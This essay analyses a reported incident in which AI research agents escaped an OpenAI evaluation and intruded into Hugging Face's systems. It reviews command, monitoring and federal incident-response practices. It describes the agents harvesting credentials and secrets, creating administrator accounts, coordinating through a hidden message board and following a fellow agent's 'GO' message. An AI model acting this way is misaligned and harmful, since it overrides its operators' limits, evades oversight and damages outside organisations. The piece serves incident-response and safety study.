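In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion. The blogger Dubach reports that the timeline's daily totals add up to 17,613 recovered actions, the first at 02:28 on July 9. If the intrusion ended around the middle of July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access, it lasted about 108 hours and averaged 2.7 actions a minute. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each action and stays busy 70% of the time can handle 1.4 a minute. At the mean pace, two reviewers on duty at a time could have read every action as it happened.

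The mean understates the pace at the busiest times. If half of the actions fell within six hours, the agents took about 24 actions a minute during that period, and keeping up would have required at least 18 reviewers. The log includes only the actions that investigators recovered, and Hugging Face described the full number as tens of thousands. Many agents worked in parallel, so a reviewer would have had to follow several lines of activity at once, and a single recorded action can run a long script.

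Some steps happened too quickly for people to respond. On July 11, agents obtained working credentials from Hugging Face's systems and shared them with other agents 26 minutes later. A responder alerted immediately would barely have had time to log in and read the alert. The agents' speed therefore mattered a good deal for Hugging Face, which had no earlier warning.

OpenAI, by contrast, was limited by how late it recognized the danger. A single decision to stop the evaluation and keep it stopped would have been enough, so its staff did not have to judge 17,613 actions. They had two weeks to make that decision between the alert of June 27 and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems. Even after the restart on July 7, more than three days remained. If the agents had worked ten times as fast, those days would have shrunk to eight or ten hours, still enough for someone who already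 knew that the agents were dangerous.

OpenAI was slow to intervene on July 19, when agents were attacking its own research systems. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. Less than halfway through that period, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They later created a new administrator account. Responders spent part of the delay working out which evaluation had set off the alert, but OpenAI has not said how they spent the rest.

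The June warning was probably less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month, or how many were harmless. The advice to continue was an understandable mistake if they saw fifty a week and all the others were harmless, but it is much harder to excuse if the alert was unusual. Deliberate damage would also have been easier to notice than what the agents did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

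### Who was in command

Neither company has publicly named an incident commander for any stage, although ICS requires one throughout. Companies rarely publish such details, so there may have been one. OpenAI says that once it understood the scope, teams from across the company joined the response and reported regularly to executives, but it does not say whether an executive or anyone below them directed the work.

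The record for June 27 is even less complete. The on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, but OpenAI does not say whom they advised or who made the decision. If nobody decided, the advice became the decision by default. ICS separates advice from assignments partly to prevent this.

The responders' June findings did not reach the people who needed them in July. The responders had traced the scanning to agents that were using an internal service as an improvised message board, which another team at OpenAI had also seen in May. A week later, agents brought down the same service, and the message board was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The outage therefore looked like a security flaw for the engineers to repair. If they had known about the message board, they might have seen that agents were cooperating across tests that OpenAI had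 meant to keep separate.

This resembles a failed transfer of command, though nobody may have thought of it as one. The June alert and the July outage were separate tickets, perhaps on separate shifts, and ICS has no handover between incidents that responders treat as unrelated. It would have helped to keep an incident log open until someone had explained the cause, and to require anyone opening a new incident to first read the recent ones on the same system. OpenAI has not said whether it kept such a log, whether the July responders had access to it, or whether the team in May told anyone what it saw.

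The agents developed a rough command structure of their own. OpenAI's summary describes an agent that asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step, and others that decided to wait for its permission. Another agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real outside company. It then read a "GO" message from a fellow agent, with a six-minute deadline, took this as authorisation and carried on. A firefighter who received such a message would ask who had given the order. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help, but it leaves the decision with the model, whereas a separate program that checks each action does not.

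A few agents recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any agent telling a member of staff. Unlike a firefighter's refusal, theirs apparently stayed in logs nobody was reading. Giving test agents a way to alert a person, and training them to use it, would be a small addition to any monitoring system.

### Stopping and restarting the tests

OpenAI was technically able to stop its agents. On July 5, responders took only hours to shut down the service the agents were abusing, and on July 19 they began ending the evaluation itself. They presumably had similar means on June 27. The record doesn't show whether the on-call staff could have used them without asking anyone, or whether they believed they could.

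The restart on July 7 is the decision that most deserves review. OpenAI had removed the shared credential that many agents used, blocked the weakness it knew about and reported that weakness to the software's developer. But by 12:06 a.m. on July 8 the agents were outside again, through a different weakness. Like the water drops at South Canyon, the repairs had left the underlying danger in place. That danger came partly from research agents trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and repairing the service did not change what those agents had learned.

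If someone had asked before the restart why the agents had attacked the service, the evaluation might have stayed closed. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, what that person knew, or whether anyone objected. An earlier halt alone might not have prevented the intrusion. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27, repaired one weakness and resumed two days later, the agents might still have reached Hugging Face in early July.

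Accounting for the agents took longer than stopping the evaluation. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the intrusion. This seems to conflict with the earlier report, unless the two statements cover different things. On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family. The equivalent in a fire would be finding another crew on the mountain six days after everyone was reported accounted for. The late discovery may have been harmless, since OpenAI describes that version as little used, but it suggests that the company had no full list of where its riskiest models were running.

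### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its staff then used their own agents to reconstruct the attack, after finding a model that would not refuse the work. The attacking agents lost their access to Hugging Face on July 13, but Hugging Face could not stop them from running at OpenAI, where they continued for six more days.

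The disclosure of July 16 brought the companies into contact by accident. OpenAI read it and contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about OpenAI's own data. For three days, the operator and the victim were talking while each held only part of the evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.

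Neither company has said when Hugging Face's staff found the server name or whether they recognised it. If they had it by July 16, they either did not recognise it or did not think it meant much, because the disclosure says the model behind the attack was unknown. They may have found it only later. If they found and recognised it early, a phone call to OpenAI could have stopped the agents several days sooner, before they gained control of a research cluster there.

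Hugging Face was right to publish before it had all the answers, because a company that waits until it knows who the attacker is may be waiting for information that only a reader of the announcement has. OpenAI also acted quickly once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

The companies seem to have exchanged information without a unified command. The lack of one probably did little damage because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion. If the agents had still been inside Hugging Face on July 20, the companies would have had to agree within minutes on whether OpenAI should stop the agents immediately or first save their memory as evidence. Nobody had authority over both companies. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not say what law enforcement did with its report.

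Hugging Face negotiated its remaining demands with OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked for remedies including the release of details for others to study and computing resources worth $100 million to build cyber defences. A less influential victim might not have had such a meeting. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

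### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI plans to centralise its response. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing safety incident plan. The procedure will state which behaviours staff must escalate and how urgently, which teams must respond, and who may make major decisions, such as pausing an activity, isolating systems, notifying victims and approving a restart.

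The most concrete change is a new default for handling alerts. OpenAI has expanded the automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop.

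On July 19, this could have paused the evaluation by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets, even if the notice and the decision had each taken the full half hour. However, the alert came from an ordinary security tool, not from the new monitors, and responders had to find the evaluation responsible before they could pause it. OpenAI is building software to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, which would reduce that delay.

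The default suits tests particularly well because no customer depends on an evaluation, and a false alarm delays some researchers by a few hours. The same rule would be much riskier for agents defending a network during an attack.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the page might not have prevented the breach. Responders received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation continue. The benefit depends on whether tired people follow the new default at five on a Sunday morning, when it means interrupting senior colleagues' work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and in the long term it aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

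In ICS terms, the plan now has trigger points, a power to stop work and a promise to settle who decides. The published version refers throughout to teams and does not put any one post in command. It also gives no procedure for handing an incident to the next shift. If the safety, security and research teams are all paged and all have 30 minutes, each could reasonably assume that another is making the decision. OpenAI could remove that risk by adding one sentence that puts whoever answers first in command until someone formally takes over.

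### The ten federal practices

On October 16, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber security agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's new term for AI. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their models had left test environments and entered real organisations' systems, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

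*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the ten practices by stage. The right-hand column gives each one's nearest equivalent in emergency response.

| Stage | Practices | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Orders given in advance; training and drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Lookouts |
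| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Records for a later review; the power to stop unsafe work |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | A check that conditions have changed before a crew goes back |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Liaison officer and public information officer |

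Several of the agencies' recommendations would have helped in July. The agencies want each company to write a policy that matches defined situations with responses, and to have software enforce it automatically. They also want a way to block or end agents' activity quickly after an incident or a near miss. They recommend that companies set criteria and severity scores for incidents, and hold drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has harmed them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to send OpenAI the server name, provided that it suspected OpenAI.

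The seventh practice directly addresses the mistake of July 7. It would be most useful if the person who verifies containment had no part in the evaluation's schedule and had to record both which weakness the agents used and why they misbehaved.

Severity scoring is less developed. The agencies ask companies to create their own scores and defer further work on them. Two companies could therefore rate the same event differently, and a company that wants to keep its tests running has a reason to rate it low. Fire services avoid some of these problems with common incident types, which determine how qualified a commander must be.

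The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator. The incident need not affect anyone outside the operator. The late June events at OpenAI would almost certainly qualify, and the May events might. A company following the guidance would therefore have treated them as incidents well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

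"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent. If an attacker plants text that takes over an agent, that is not primarily a control incident, even though the victim's logs may look the same. Hugging Face could not have told the difference on July 13. The distinction later helps investigators decide whether to retrain the model or secure its inputs, but responders should not have to settle it before they act. In both cases, a company should first stop the agent, cut its access and save the evidence.

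The guidance includes much of what ICS offers, but apparently not an incident commander, the central post in ICS. Neither the ten headings nor the summaries by Hale and Johnson mention one, or a rule for transferring command. The closest the guidance comes, according to Johnson, is advising executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. This is sensible for restarts, because there is time and an executive can resist pressure from researchers, but it could do harm if staff thought they needed permission to pause. On July 19 an executive would have been deciding before dawn, knowing less about the system than the engineer who called.

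Federal agencies do recommend a named leader elsewhere. On September 2, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries issued advice on how service providers should communicate in a crisis, according to SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies told providers to designate an incident lead, a communications lead and a single spokesperson. If a company needs a named leader to handle an outage, it presumably also needs one to handle agents that have broken into another company.

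Drills could expose the gap with little effort. An exercise based on the July incident would give one shift a puzzling alert on a Saturday and let it decide to continue. A week later, a different shift would face an outage on the same system. The organisers would see whether the second shift learned what the first had found, who it thought was in command, and whether anyone asked for a reason before restarting. Most drills would miss this problem because they last an afternoon and keep the same people in the room throughout.

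The agencies also want companies to work with independent outside auditors and to avoid relying on AI alone to monitor their test models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Both positions are reasonable. AI monitors can pick out the few events that deserve attention, but the weak point in June was people's response to an event that a tool had already flagged.

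### NIST's report on managing incidents

NIST has begun broader work on incidents that involve AI. Its Internal Report 8621 records a workshop held on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, says that the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The ten practices are narrower and concentrate on training and testing. The workshop participants could not have taken the intrusion into account, because it happened two months later.

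The report leaves some tasks for later, including clarifying how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what. It also calls for better sharing of incident information, new resources for model developers, and an update to SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to cyber incident response. The ten practices already build on the current edition of that guide.

The missing rules belong in the update, because organisations far beyond the AI industry use the guide. It could ask every operator of agents to name a post whose holder takes command when an agent misbehaves and can stop it without further approval, to require a spoken and written handover at each change of shift, and to publish a telephone number that someone answers at weekends.
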